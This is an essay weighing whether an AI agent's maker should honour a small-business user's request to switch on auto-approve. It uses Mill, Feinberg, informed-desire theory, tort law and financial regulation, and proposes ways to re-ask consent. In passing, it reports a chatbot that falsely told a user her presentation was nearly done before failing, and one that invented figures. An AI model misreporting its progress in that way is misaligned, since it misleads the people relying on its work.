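The best-known defence of leaving people to take their own risks is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Applied to Ana, Mill's argument is:

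1. An adult of ordinary understanding should be free to do things that affect only her own interests, as long as she accepts the consequences.
2. Ana is such an adult, and turning on auto-approve affects only her own interests.
3. Ana should therefore be free to turn it on.

Some of the agent's work also affects her customers and suppliers, but suppose for now that Ana alone would bear any loss.

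Mill defends this freedom partly because a voluntary choice is evidence that the person finds what she has chosen desirable, or at least endurable. He also argues that people develop by choosing, and quotes Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that the purpose of a human being is to develop her powers as fully and harmoniously as possible.

Ana's inexperience weakens the argument from evidence. She has put up with the prompts for two months, so her request is good evidence of how much they annoy her. But she may not have considered losing the customer list, which makes her request poor evidence that she could endure that loss.

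The argument from development is stronger. Feinberg (1971) warns in *Legal Paternalism* that adults who lose the right to choose for themselves will soon lose the power of rational judgment. Ana exercises her judgment when she decides which folders an agent may change without asking, but hardly does so when she clicks "allow" a hundred times a month. She will learn from her choice of folders only if she finds out when it goes wrong.

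Mill was writing about laws and social pressure, and a company that withholds a setting restricts Ana less than a law would, because she can buy another agent. But Mill objected to bans on selling a product because they infringe the buyer's liberty. If every company withheld auto-approve, Ana would be in much the same position as if the law forbade it.

### Everyone's first choice

Another argument for respecting Ana's choice, which does not depend on Mill, is that inexperience alone cannot make her acceptance of a risk invalid. If people had to experience a harm before they could accept the risk of it, nobody could validly agree to a first operation or a first loan.

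This argument seems sound, and it applies to newcomers as much as to users with a failure-free record. It rules out a policy of ignoring all requests from users who have never seen a failure. But it doesn't show that inexperience is irrelevant, since we let people drive for the first time only with an instructor beside them.

The argument is also weaker for software than for surgery. A patient cannot try a day of paralysis before agreeing to a spinal operation, but Ana can watch her agent delete a folder from a practice copy. There is more reason to ask people to get the relevant experience first when they can do so easily and safely. This still places some burden on them. Mill opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase of poison because it would make legitimate purchases expensive and sometimes impossible. Requiring Ana to complete a training course before her agent could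 correct a web page unprompted would be the same mistake on a small scale.

### The unsafe bridge

Mill allows an exception when a man is about to cross a bridge that an official knows to be unsafe and there is no time to warn him. The official may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only possibly dangerous, Mill thinks the official should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

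By this standard the company should warn Ana and then do as she asks, since any one action is very unlikely to fail and there is plenty of time to warn her. Over many actions, however, a small risk makes at least one failure very likely. If her agent fails seriously once in 1,000 actions, it has a 91% chance of doing so at least once in two years. Auto-approve still differs from an unsafe bridge, because nobody would agree to fall into a river in order to cross it, while Ana could reasonably accept an occasional failure in exchange for fewer interruptions.

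Mill's exception for absorbed people matters more. A user who is halfway through a spreadsheet and switches to auto-approve from an approval prompt may well be too absorbed to consider what she is agreeing to. Ana thought of the request herself when no action was waiting for her approval, so the exception applies less to her.

Mill also supports compulsory labels on poisons, because a buyer "cannot wish not to know" that the product is poisonous. A clear statement of what auto-approve could destroy is easy to justify on the same grounds, even to users who find warnings tedious.

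### Feinberg and choices that are voluntary enough

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg developed the idea behind the bridge into *soft paternalism*, which permits interfering with a choice only when it is not sufficiently informed and voluntary, or temporarily, to find out whether it is. He opposed *hard paternalism*, which would protect competent adults even from their fully voluntary choices. As Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg held that coercion, factual mistakes, faulty reasoning, strong emotion and lack of careful thought all make a choice less voluntary. A choice need only be *voluntary enough*, but the standard rises with the size and irreversibility of the possible harm.

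Soft paternalism supports the following argument for discounting Ana's choice:

1. Others may interfere with a choice that could harm the chooser if it is not voluntary enough, or briefly in order to find out.
2. A mistake about an important fact makes a choice less voluntary.
3. Ana may be mistaken about what auto-approve could destroy, and some of the losses would be permanent.
4. The company may therefore delay her request while it finds out what she believes.

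A clear example of such a mistake is a person reaching for a shaker of poison that she thinks is table salt. Ana would make a similar mistake if she believed that everything the agent deletes goes to a recycle bin, when some of it does not.

A mistaken estimate of the failure rate is harder to classify. If Ana thinks her agent fails once in 10,000 actions but it fails once in 1,000, the mistake matters, because auto-approve saves her time only if the agent fails less than about once in 2,400 actions. But if the company has no reliable rate of its own, it can't claim that hers is wrong.

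The argument justifies very little interference. *Mill versus Paternalism* quotes Feinberg's rule, which allows temporary intervention to establish whether a choice is voluntary. The company could ask Ana what she would do if the customer list disappeared. If she said that she has a nightly backup and restored a file from it last week, the company would have no reason to discount her choice on this point. It would have a reason if she said that she would ask the agent to get the list back.

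Critics attack soft paternalism from opposite sides. Some think it interferes too much. Feinberg compared a person's control over her life to a nation's sovereignty, but Arneson points out that sovereign nations are entitled to base their policies on delusions. The United States may not send troops into Mexico to correct its government's economic theories, for example. By this reasoning, others should respect Ana's choice even if she has her facts wrong.

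Feinberg answers that a nonvoluntary choice is not really the person's own. Arneson finds this exaggerated, because an impulsive person may be acting entirely in character when she takes a foolish risk, and may stand by it even if it ends badly. His reply is good when the person hasn't thought carefully, but much less convincing when she has the facts wrong, since even the most impulsive diner does not want poison on her food.

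Arneson thinks that soft paternalism interferes too little. One of his examples is a law requiring people who walk in the woods during hunting season to wear bright red. Feinberg could defend the law without hard paternalism, because some walkers would not have thought about the danger, public hospitals would have to treat the wounded, and hunters would suffer from having shot someone. Arneson then imagines that all the walkers understand the risk, their insurance pays for treatment, and the hunters feel no guilt. The law still seems sensible to him, so he concludes that protecting the walkers from their own choices is reason enough for it.

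People who share Feinberg's view of liberty will probably not share that reaction. But Arneson also observes that interferences differ enormously in how much freedom they take away. A seat-belt law restricts a driver far less than a religious government does when it dictates how she must live. Suppose 2 of Ana's 100 monthly actions are permanent deletions. Keeping prompts for those two would take her about two minutes a month and leave her free to choose for the other 98. Feinberg might not have objected to this either. His absolute ban on hard paternalism applied to the criminal law, and he accepted cigarette taxes meant to discourage smoking.

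### What a better-informed Ana would want

People often want different things once they know more about their options. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) gives the example of someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tasted it. Eating it would benefit him even though he doesn't want it now. *Full-information accounts* of well-being therefore hold that what is good for a person depends on what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts, including what each option would be like.

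Richard Brandt held in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) that rational desires are those that would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant information. Peter Railton instead asked what a fully informed version of a person would want her to want in her actual situation. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, explains why this difference matters. A labourer who had learned advanced mathematics might long to work on a difficult theorem, but that would not make working on it good for the labourer who had never studied the subject. Similarly, an expert version of Ana might enjoy reading every command her agent runs, but Railton's test depends on what that expert would recommend to Ana as she is, looking after a furniture shop.

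This gives another argument for discounting her choice:

1. What is good for Ana is what a fully informed Ana would want her to want.
2. A fully informed Ana would want her to keep the prompts.
3. Keeping the prompts is therefore good for Ana, even though she wants to turn them off.

The argument is about what is good for Ana. Showing that the company may impose that good on her requires a further step, which Feinberg would reject because he thought a person's right to choose takes priority over her own good.

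The idea of a fully informed Ana also has a problem. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argues that the whole approach is unworkable. In his later article, he recalls one of his examples, choosing between all the first kisses a person might have. To know what each would be like, she would have to experience it as someone who had never kissed anyone. She could do that only once, so there is no single point of view from which she could compare them all.

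*Against utilitarianism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes two ways an informed person might compare options by experiencing them, both of which Sobel considered and rejected. She might live through the options one after another and remember them all, but her memories would change how she experienced the later ones. Or she might forget each option before trying the next, but then she would make separate judgments that might conflict, and nobody could resolve the conflict. Some replies to Sobel accept that the comparison will be imperfect. As a commenter on the post points out, we can tell that a day spent reading a good book is better than a day being beaten up by baboons.

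Sobel's objection applies to Ana to some extent. Part of the appeal of auto-approve is being able to forget about the agent. A user who has lost a customer list to an agent may never feel that carefree again, while one who has used an agent happily for years does not know what the loss is like, so neither fully understands both sides of the choice.

But Ana is choosing a software setting, not comparing whole lives. Most of what she needs to know is ordinary information, such as how often the agent fails, whether her backup works, and how long a repair would take. She can know all of this at once. Despite the difficulties, Sobel still considers informed-desire accounts the most plausible theory of well-being available. Ana can seek better information without settling what a perfectly informed person would want.

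### Users who saw failures and carried on

The assumption that a better-informed Ana would keep the prompts needs evidence too. Some of the most relevant evidence comes from *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, July 2026), a study of 51 daily users of AI chatbots in the United States, Germany and Singapore. The researchers collected video diaries, visited participants' homes and offices, and interviewed them about how they used AI and how it affected their lives.

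Many participants had seen serious errors and kept using AI much as before. Rhonda, a business owner, had asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She never considered giving up AI, because she believed it had helped her with much more important things, including escaping a religious cult. Sal, a medical student, found that a chatbot had invented a key figure in its investment advice. He laughed it off, saying "it isn't supposed to be reliable."

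Beacock and colleagues conclude that these users weighed what they gained from AI against the problems its errors caused, and usually found the gains greater. If so, the company can't assume that seeing a failure would change Ana's mind. She might know exactly what a failure was like and still prefer fewer interruptions.

The study is weaker evidence about users in general. Everyone in it used AI daily, so people who had given up after a bad failure were missing. The researchers collected their data between April and June 2025, when few people used agents, so most of the errors were wrong answers or unfinished work. Rhonda could still write her own presentation after such an error, but Ana could not recreate a deleted customer list in ten hours. The researchers also acknowledge that participants may have been wrong about what they gained.

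Another finding was that people with unstable lives tended to use AI for more sensitive matters, with fewer limits, and reported the largest gains. Those who valued AI most may therefore have been among the least able to cope with a serious failure, which makes it harder to treat satisfaction as a sign that a risk is acceptable.

Teddy, a salesman, said a risk was worth taking if an error was unlikely and would do little harm, and many participants seemed to follow this rule. By that rule, Ana should let the agent update web pages without asking, but the rule doesn't justify letting it delete her records.

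### Whether a software failure is a transformative experience

Some experiences may change people so much that no amount of information could prepare them. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if a person cannot know what it is like without having it, and *personally transformative* if it changes her core values or priorities. A *transformative experience* is both. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives tasting durian, a pungent fruit, as an example of an epistemically transformative experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives having a child as Paul's standard example of an experience that is both.

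*Transformative experience and the principle of informed consent in medicine* (Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon, 2023) explains why these experiences cause trouble for the usual theory of rational choice. Under this theory, a person should multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total. If she can't know what an outcome would be like, she can't give it a value. She might still choose to try durian for the first time because she values discovering new tastes. But if the experience would also change what she values, she doesn't know whether to use her present values or her future ones.

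Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon describe a cancer patient whose surgeons removed part of his mouth and rebuilt it with skin from his forearm. (They based their cases on real ones but changed the details.) The surgeons had explained how the operation would affect his eating and speech, and answered his questions. Six months later he agreed that they had told him what to expect, but he was deeply unhappy in a way he struggled to describe. More information might not have helped him.

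A warning can inform Ana's choice about most software failures, even though she has never seen her agent fail, because they resemble mishaps she already knows, such as losing a file. *Expecting the Unexpected* argues that such resemblances give people partial knowledge of a new experience, often enough to choose rationally. A warning could not properly inform her about a failure unlike anything she had experienced. A lost week of work may change Ana's opinion of her agent, but it is unlikely to change what she wants from life.

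A failure that cost Ana the business or her home might be a transformative experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists tragedies as possible examples, and financial ruin could reasonably count as a tragedy. For less extreme failures, Ana's inexperience is mostly a lack of information, and the company can supply much of it in advance. That weakens the case for discounting her choice simply because she has not yet experienced a failure.

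But the information has to apply to people like Ana. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from the philosopher Sarah Moss. Suppose half of all people who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. Someone who doesn't know whether she will have an epidural can't just conclude that her own chance is 50%. Likewise, suppose 90% of all users recover their files after a deletion, but only 20% of those without a backup do. If the company knows both figures and gives Ana only the first, it has told her very little about her own risk.

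### Whether the later judgment is better

Suppose Ana turns on auto-approve, the agent deletes the customer list, and she wishes she had kept the approval prompts. She knows more now than when she made the choice, but her new judgment isn't necessarily more reliable, because a failure can distort her judgment as well as improve it.

A failure that happens early can make the agent seem much less reliable than it is. Ana's reaction may also change with time, as the young drivers' caution did in the months after a crash. "The experienced Ana" might therefore make one choice the morning after a failure and a different one months later.

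Sobel's 2009 article describes how a careful experimenter would find out which ice cream a person likes best. The experimenter would cleanse her palate between flavours and vary their order, so that the taste of toothpaste, say, did not spoil the first one. Asking Ana about auto-approve an hour after she has lost her customer list is like offering her ice cream just after she has brushed her teeth. She may have good reasons for her answer, but the recent loss may also distort it.

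People can also adapt so thoroughly that they approve of whatever happened to them. Paul (2014), in *Transformative Experience*, imagines a person deciding whether to become a vampire. All her friends and relatives have already become vampires and tell her it is wonderful. Their enthusiasm doesn't help her much, because they are judging as vampires. A user who has spent a year repairing an agent's mistakes might likewise recommend auto-approve because the repairs no longer bother her.

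Feinberg gave a person's later self no special authority. Arneson illustrates this with young people who choose to smoke because it suits their self-image, though they know older smokers tend to regret it. In Feinberg's view, the regret they expect to feel does not justify a ban, just as a borrower's later regret does not cancel a debt.

The smokers in this example know the relevant facts when they choose, and later come to care more about their health. Ana might instead discover that her backup had never worked. Her regret would then reveal that she was already mistaken when she chose, and Feinberg's own theory would count that choice as less voluntary. But if she knew that her backup was unreliable, accepted the risk and was unlucky, her regret would not show that the choice was invalid. In either case she can turn the setting off, since changing her mind is reason enough to stop taking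 a risk.

### Risks to other people

People other than Ana could also bear losses, though all these arguments are based on the assumption that only she would. The agent could email one customer's address to another, publish a supplier's prices, or cancel an order that a carpenter is relying on. Even the customer list may not be Ana's to risk, because she looks after the shop's accounts and may not own it.

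Mill holds people accountable for conduct that harms others, and Feinberg's argument against paternalism assumes we can separate this from conduct that mainly affects the person herself. Ana's consent covers her own losses. However well she understands the agent, she cannot accept a risk on a customer's behalf unless the customer has authorised her to.

Suppose, as before, that auto-approve saves Ana one minute per action and that she loses 2,400 minutes to each serious failure she would otherwise have stopped. If each such failure also exposes 300 customers' details, and each customer spends 20 minutes dealing with the consequences, the customers lose 6,000 minutes between them. The total loss is then 8,400 minutes, so counting the customers' time lowers the break-even failure rate from 1 in 2,400 actions to 1 in 8,400.

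If the agent fails once in 5,000 actions, Ana gains about 43 hours over that span, while her customers lose 100. She could choose auto-approve with perfect information and sound reasoning and still leave people worse off overall. Seeing more failures wouldn't solve this unless it also made her care about her customers' time.

This doesn't mean Ana needs every customer's permission before turning on auto-approve. People impose small risks on one another whenever they drive, and Ana could send an email to the wrong person without an agent's help. Mill also denied that harm to others always justifies interference. The winner of a competitive examination, for example, disappoints the other candidates but has done nothing wrong. It is more reasonable to require Ana to take the precautions her customers could fairly expect, such as keeping an approval prompt for messages that contain their details.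 The shop's owner could approve the use of the agent in general, but that wouldn't entitle either of them to be careless with other people's information.

### What courts ask about an accepted risk

In tort law, which deals with compensation for injuries and other losses, the traditional defence of *assumption of risk* prevents someone from recovering damages if she knew about a danger, understood it and freely chose to face it.

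In *Murphy v. Steeplechase Amusement Co.* (1929), New York's highest court heard the case of James Murphy, who broke his kneecap at Coney Island on the Flopper, a moving belt on which people tried to stay upright. He had watched other people fall before he stepped on. Judge Benjamin Cardozo ruled against him, writing that "the timorous may stay at home", but added that the case would have been different if the dangers had been obscure or unobserved.

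Murphy could accept the risk of falling without having fallen before, because he had seen other people fall. Ana could similarly learn about an agent's failures from other users, without waiting for one of her own. But many of those failures are obscure in Cardozo's sense. Lemkin could not see that his test application shared a database with the live one, whereas anyone can see that a moving belt may throw them off.

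The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential 1965 summary of American law, limits the defence to cases where the injured person expressly agreed to bear the risk or actually knew about and appreciated it. Showing that a sensible person would have known is not enough. A general warning that an agent may make errors would be weak evidence that Ana appreciated the danger of an unrecoverable deletion. Express agreements, such as terms of service, can transfer a loss to someone who never read them, although courts refuse to enforce some of these clauses.

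Most American states have since replaced much of the doctrine with *comparative fault*, under which a court divides responsibility between the parties. If Ana lost $10,000 and a jury found her 30% responsible because of her choice, she would recover $7,000.

Dworkin's *Paternalism* lists rules that disallow the assumption-of-risk defence among the laws people justify on paternalist grounds. These rules need not stop anyone from taking a risk. A company that had to pay for some of Ana's losses could still let her use auto-approve, and it would have more reason to make the setting safe. It might also raise its prices, so cautious customers would pay for some of the losses of bold ones.

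Sharing losses would also reduce a conflict of interest. The company benefits if Ana uses its agent more, so if it pays nothing when auto-approve goes wrong, it has an obvious motive to say it is respecting her choice when it is doing what is convenient for itself. Mill was wary of people who profit from encouraging others to take risks. He thought alcohol sellers' interest in promoting drunkenness justified restrictions on them that would otherwise violate liberty.

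### How investment firms test a customer's knowledge

MiFID II, which has applied since January 2018, is the European Union's main law on investment services. It has a procedure for customers who may not understand what they are buying. When a customer chooses a complex product without advice, the firm must ask about her knowledge and experience of that type of product (an *appropriateness test*). If the firm concludes that the product is not appropriate for her, it must warn her but may then let her buy it. If she refuses to answer, it must warn her that it cannot judge whether the product is appropriate. Firms can skip the test for simpler products, such as ordinary listed shares, when the customer has asked for them herself.

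This is close to what Mill recommended for dangers that are not certain, and an AI company could do the same. The company could ask Ana whether she has ever restored a deleted file and what the agent can access, warn her about any gaps in her answers, and then let her decide. It might not need to test her before she lets the agent correct web pages.

The law's idea of experience would need to change, though. Firms ask about the nature, volume and frequency of a customer's past transactions, so someone who has made 200 trades in a rising market may seem well qualified. Ana's 200 approvals would make her look experienced in the same way, although she has never noticed a failure. Asking how she would recover from a loss would be more useful than counting her successes.

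MiFID II requires more of a firm when it recommends an investment or manages a customer's money. The firm must assess whether the investment is *suitable* for the customer, including whether she could bear the losses. By analogy, a company that makes auto-approve the default, or recommends it in a prompt, takes on some of an adviser's responsibility, and would have less right to say that it only gave the user what she asked for.

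Warning people and then letting them proceed does not always protect them enough. In 2018 the European Securities and Markets Authority, an EU financial regulator, reported that 74% to 89% of retail accounts typically lost money on contracts for difference, a way of betting on price movements, often with borrowed money. It still let customers make these bets, but it limited how much they could borrow and required firms to ensure that customers could not lose more than the money in their accounts. An agent that could spend at most $50 a day without asking, or that kept every deleted file for a month, would protect Ana in a similar way.

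### When each answer is strongest

The arguments support different answers for different parts of Ana's request. If a single switch controlled everything the agent does, the company would have to be too strict about web pages or too lax about customer records.

| What the agent could do without asking | Could Ana undo it? | Who would bear the loss? | Most defensible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword a web page | Yes, in minutes | Mostly Ana | Respect her choice |
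| Edit the accounts, with a tested backup | Yes, if she notices the error | Ana and the shop's owner | Respect it for now and revisit it |
| Delete the only copy of the customer list | No | Ana, the owner and customers | Keep the prompt |
| Email customers' details to a supplier | No | Mostly customers | Keep the prompt, whatever Ana's experience |

The case for respecting an inexperienced user's choice is strongest when the harm is small, she can reverse it, and it falls on her. She can learn from such a mistake, and even as a newcomer she is the best judge of whether the interruptions are worth avoiding. However, she has to notice the mistake in time to reverse the harm. She can correct a faulty tax formula in a minute, but that won't help if the tax office has already received the wrong return.

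Discounting Ana's choice is easiest to justify when the loss would be large and permanent and she has not shown that she understands it. Permanence alone is not enough, since an email with a spelling mistake can't be unsent either, and hardly anyone needs protection from that. The company should also choose the mildest measure that works. A prompt before a permanent deletion still lets her go ahead, whereas removing auto-approve entirely would take away a lot of harmless convenience. If she shows that she has a working backup, the loss is no longer permanent and there is much less reason for the prompt.

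Ana's experience matters much less when other people would bear the loss. A user who has seen ten failures may be better at preventing the next one, which is a good reason to trust her with more control. But she has no more right than a newcomer to accept the risk of failure on her customers' behalf.

Revisiting the choice makes most sense when the harm is moderate and recoverable but could build up unnoticed, or when the failure rate is uncertain. Ana's decision to let the agent edit the accounts might be reasonable today but unreasonable after an update that lets it file her tax return. Refusing the permission now because of what the agent might do later would be excessive, but her answer shouldn't be treated as settled once the agent's abilities have changed.

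## When and how to ask users again

Letting Ana's agent edit the accounts "for now" means little unless somebody revisits the decision. The company has to decide what will trigger a new question, what to ask, which setting applies if Ana doesn't answer, and how much of her time the question is worth.

### When a question is worth the interruption

The company should ask again when:

chance that her answer changes × loss the change would avoid > cost of asking

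Suppose Ana has switched on auto-approve and the company then replaces the agent's model. The company estimates a 1 in 20 chance that the new model fails seriously once in 1,000 actions on work like hers. If it does, she would want her approval prompts back. At 100 actions a month, those failures would take up 240 minutes of her time a month on average, while auto-approve saves her 100. Going back to prompts would then save her 140 minutes a month, or 840 over six months. A 1 in 20 chance of saving 840 minutes is an average saving of 42 minutes, and she needs perhaps three minutes to read a summary and choose.

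The effect on her attention is harder to estimate. The catch rate of Anthropic's testers fell from about 17% to 5% over 50 prompts, or roughly a quarter of a percentage point per prompt. Suppose one of the prompts Ana keeps will some day concern a deletion that would lose her 2,400 minutes. If an extra question makes her a quarter of a percentage point less likely to stop it, she loses about six more minutes on average, which brings the total to nine. This is a crude estimate, since her attention may recover overnight.

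Those six minutes don't affect whether to ask again after a change of model, but they can make a routine reminder not worth sending. If there is a 1 in 200 chance that Ana would change her answer after an uneventful month, asking her is worth about four minutes, which is more than the reading time but less than the total time it takes.

The loss avoided also depends on how well the alternative works. If Ana would stop only half the failures when prompted, going back to prompts would avoid 120 minutes of loss over six months, and the question after the model change would be worth six minutes, less than the time it takes up. If she panics and gives up a good setting, the change causes a loss. The company can at least estimate how often answers change by asking a small random sample of users after each update before it interrupts everyone.

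*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) uses similar reasoning to decide when an agent should pause during a single task. The model compares the time a user spends confirming the work with the time needed to find an early mistake, correct it and have the agent redo everything after it. The resulting schedule was tested on 48 people supervising simulated agents. Compared with checking only at the end, it cut the time per task by 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 preferred it.

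Their model assumes that a user who checks a step can tell whether it is right, but in their preliminary study, people missed an error in 5 of 40 trials. A standing permission is also harder to check than a finished step, because Ana has to judge work the agent hasn't done yet.

### What should trigger the question

| Trigger | What it can catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Three months pass | Settings the user has forgotten | Often nothing has changed |
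| The agent completes 500 actions | Growing exposure to a rare failure | A long clean record is usually a reason to worry less |
| The company changes the model | A change in reliability | Many updates make no difference to the user |
| The agent gets a new tool or a wider task | A kind of harm the user never considered | The software has to recognise the change |
| The user notices a failure | New evidence about the agent | Hidden failures never trigger it |

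*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term *authorization decay* for permission that was valid when the user gave it but has since become stale or excessive. An expiry date helps only partly, because the permission may long outlast the job or run out halfway through it. Users who are asked too often get tired, choose "remember my approval" and end up granting more than before.

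A change in what the agent can do is usually a better reason to ask users again than a set date. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) propose attaching two limits to each permission. The first lists the changes after which the permission remains valid, and the second caps what the agent may ever do under it. Ana's permission for supplier emails might remain valid after a switch to a new model but lapse if the agent gained access to her bank. It would never cover payments, whichever model the agent used.

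Zhang and Zhang also point out that the risk can change while the agent stays the same. An agent that moves from drafting a message to sending it has the same model and tools, but its next mistake will reach another person. A company that asked again only after software updates would miss this change in risk. Their proposal is a design with a mathematical proof, which assumes that separate software monitors and controls everything the agent does.

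*Anumati* (2026) describes a scheme for consent between agents and online services that detects changes automatically. Each consent record includes a digital fingerprint of the agent's model, tools and instructions. A changed fingerprint, a new policy or a new person behind the agent triggers a new review. Even a one-word edit to the instructions would change the fingerprint. Software can repeat the review every time, but Ana would soon stop reading if she were asked that often. The scheme lets a financial service require new consent after any change, and a low-stakes service require it only after a new version. A product for people could vary its triggers in the same way.

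Users can't foresee every kind of action either. In the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people could write rules for four categories of action. Five of the assistant's 18 actions fit none of these categories and ran automatically. The first action of an unfamiliar kind is therefore a good time to ask.

The most obvious time to ask users for consent again is after they notice a failure. But if the users Mittal and colleagues surveyed are right about which failures stay hidden, people may notice clumsy sentences and miss leaked records.

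### Asking just after a failure

Liang and colleagues' study of disasters in simulated villages offers some evidence on when to ask again. Of the 681 people hit by a disaster, 474 moved house straight after their first one. But 185 of them moved within the same village, where the risk was identical, and others moved to the second risky village. Only about 27% of the 681 moved to the safe village.

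The moves to safety didn't last. Among the 261 people who suffered three or more disasters, about a fifth moved to the safe village after each disaster the researchers examined, and all of them must have gone back to a risky village to be hit again. If Ana's company asked her for a permanent decision an hour after a failure, she might likewise make a change that doesn't reduce her risk, or one she reverses within weeks.

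However, people did think harder after a disaster. Those who left the village with rare, large disasters after one had struck took 11.2 seconds longer over that choice than over the one before. Those who left it at a quiet time took only about 5.9 seconds longer. Users may therefore give more attention to a question asked straight after a failure than to one asked when nothing has gone wrong recently.

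These participants already knew the odds, so they learned nothing about them from a disaster, but Ana does learn from a failure. Suppose, as before, that she treats a report of one serious failure in 5,000 actions as if she had watched those actions herself. If her agent failed on its 201st action, her estimate would become 2 in 5,201, or about 1 in 2,600. That is double her previous estimate, which is worth knowing, but it is still just below the break-even rate of 1 in 2,400, so turning auto-approve off for good would be an overreaction.

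The company could ask twice. Right after the failure, it could restore prompts for the kind of action that went wrong and help the user repair the damage. Some weeks later, it could show her what has happened since and ask what she wants in the long run. We can't infer from the simulation how many weeks to wait, because its rounds lasted seconds and its losses were only points.

### How other fields revisit a choice

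Medical research has the closest equivalent to asking users again. American rules require researchers, where appropriate, to promise to tell participants about significant new findings that might affect their willingness to continue. Researchers also commonly ask for consent again when a child in a long study becomes an adult. In both cases, researchers act because the facts or the person have changed, rather than on a fixed schedule.

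Dynamic consent adds a website that shows participants new uses of their samples. Ana could have a similar page listing what her agent may do without asking and what it has done under each permission. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues wanted a permanent place to see which permissions were active. A page like this doesn't interrupt anyone, but it helps only people who visit it. Evaluations of dynamic consent have mostly examined whether participants like and use it, so it is still unclear whether it leads to better choices.

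Cooling-off periods let buyers change their minds after a sale. European Union law gives people 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases, and an American rule gives them three business days after many doorstep sales. Jeff Sovern surveyed American sellers for *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (2014) and found that buyers rarely cancelled. Most may have been content, or may have forgotten they could cancel. Ana can't return two weeks of the agent's actions as she could a purchase, so her cooling-off period would have to delay the riskier permissions or keep every deleted file recoverable until it ended.

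Graduated driver licensing has much better evidence. New drivers begin under supervision, then drive alone with limits on night driving or young passengers, and later receive a full licence. *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers* (Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling, 2011), a Cochrane review of evaluations of these schemes, found that crashes among 16-year-olds typically fell by about 15% in the first year, after adjusting for population.

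Part of the benefit may come from teenagers driving less, and some of the risk may only have moved to later years. In *Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers* (2011), Masten, Foss and Marshall found that the stricter American schemes were associated with 26% fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-olds but 12% more among 18-year-olds. One possible reason is that some teenagers waited until 18, when the restrictions no longer applied, and started driving with no practice. Similarly, Ana will learn little about how an agent behaves on its own if the company makes her approve everything for a year. The company would do better to release the reversible permissions early, so that she can practice while mistakes are easy to undo.

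Phones have the least burdensome method of asking again. Since 2020, Google's Android system has let people grant some permissions for one use only, and it withdraws permissions from apps that the owner hasn't opened for several months. The owner sees a request again only if she goes back to the app. A rule like this wouldn't affect Ana's agent as a whole, because she uses it every week, but the company could apply the rule to each permission separately. If the agent hasn't emailed a customer for three months, its permission to do so could lapse with almost no inconvenience to her.

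Research on AI agents has adopted little of this so far. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, describes many mechanisms for granting and checking an agent's permissions but almost none for revoking them when circumstances change or making them expire.

### What happens if the user doesn't answer

Anthropic had to decide when and how to ask a large number of users again in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. It announced the change on 7 August, a week before it took effect for the Pro, Max and Team plans. The change applied automatically to people who had never set a default. Those who had set a different default might see a one-time prompt asking whether they wanted to switch. Pinned defaults, including those set by a team's administrator, stayed as they were. Enterprise customers had to opt in at first, which gave their administrators time to review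 the change. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the new default to most of its Claude apps.

If users said nothing, the company switched those who had never chosen a setting to the new default, but it asked those who had chosen one before changing it. This distinction is reasonable because a deliberate choice is better evidence of what someone wants than a setting she never touched. But some users had looked at the old default, liked being asked, and left it alone, and their settings files looked the same as those of people who had never opened the menu.

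Auto mode also suspends some earlier permissions without asking. For example, a rule allowing all Python commands stops applying in auto mode, because it would let commands skip the classifier. The rule stays in the settings file and applies again when the user leaves auto mode. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to approval prompts, even if the user has noticed nothing wrong.

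The company could treat Ana's silence differently depending on the permission. If she ignores a question about web pages, the agent can carry on as before. If she ignores one about permanent deletions after a change of model, the agent should go back to asking before it permanently deletes anything. The question should describe what has changed in terms she understands, for example that the agent deleted 14 files last month and can now reach the folder with her invoices. She can answer that more easily than a general question about whether she still trusts the agent.

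### Agents that learn when to stop asking

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* predicts that constant requests for consent will fail, as cookie banners have. It suggests that an assistant could learn what its user wants and ask only when the agent departs from it. It leaves open how large a departure should trigger a question.

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a programming agent that works roughly as follows. After each approval or refusal, the agent updates a statistical model that scores proposed actions using 13 features, such as the size of the change and how often the developer has refused similar actions. It takes high-scoring actions silently, takes middle-scoring ones but lists them in a summary, and asks for approval before taking low-scoring ones. Five approvals for one file make the agent less likely to ask about it again, while three refusals make it more likely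 to ask.

The agent also infers that a developer wants fewer questions once she has approved at least 90% of past requests. Claude Code users approve 97% of theirs, so the typical user would pass this test whether or not she reads the prompts. Ana has 200 approvals and no refusals. If the test covered her whole history, she would have to refuse the next 23 requests to fall below 90%, which would take almost a year at two prompts a month. If it covered only her last 20 decisions, three refusals would be enough. Shukla and colleagues leave this kind of weighting to future work.

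Early choices can also become fixed because an agent that stops asking gets little new evidence of what the user wants. Once it no longer asks Ana about supplier emails, she has no chance to refuse one, so it relies mainly on the approvals she gave in her first weeks. Occasionally asking about a randomly chosen action would keep the record up to date, though each question would interrupt her.

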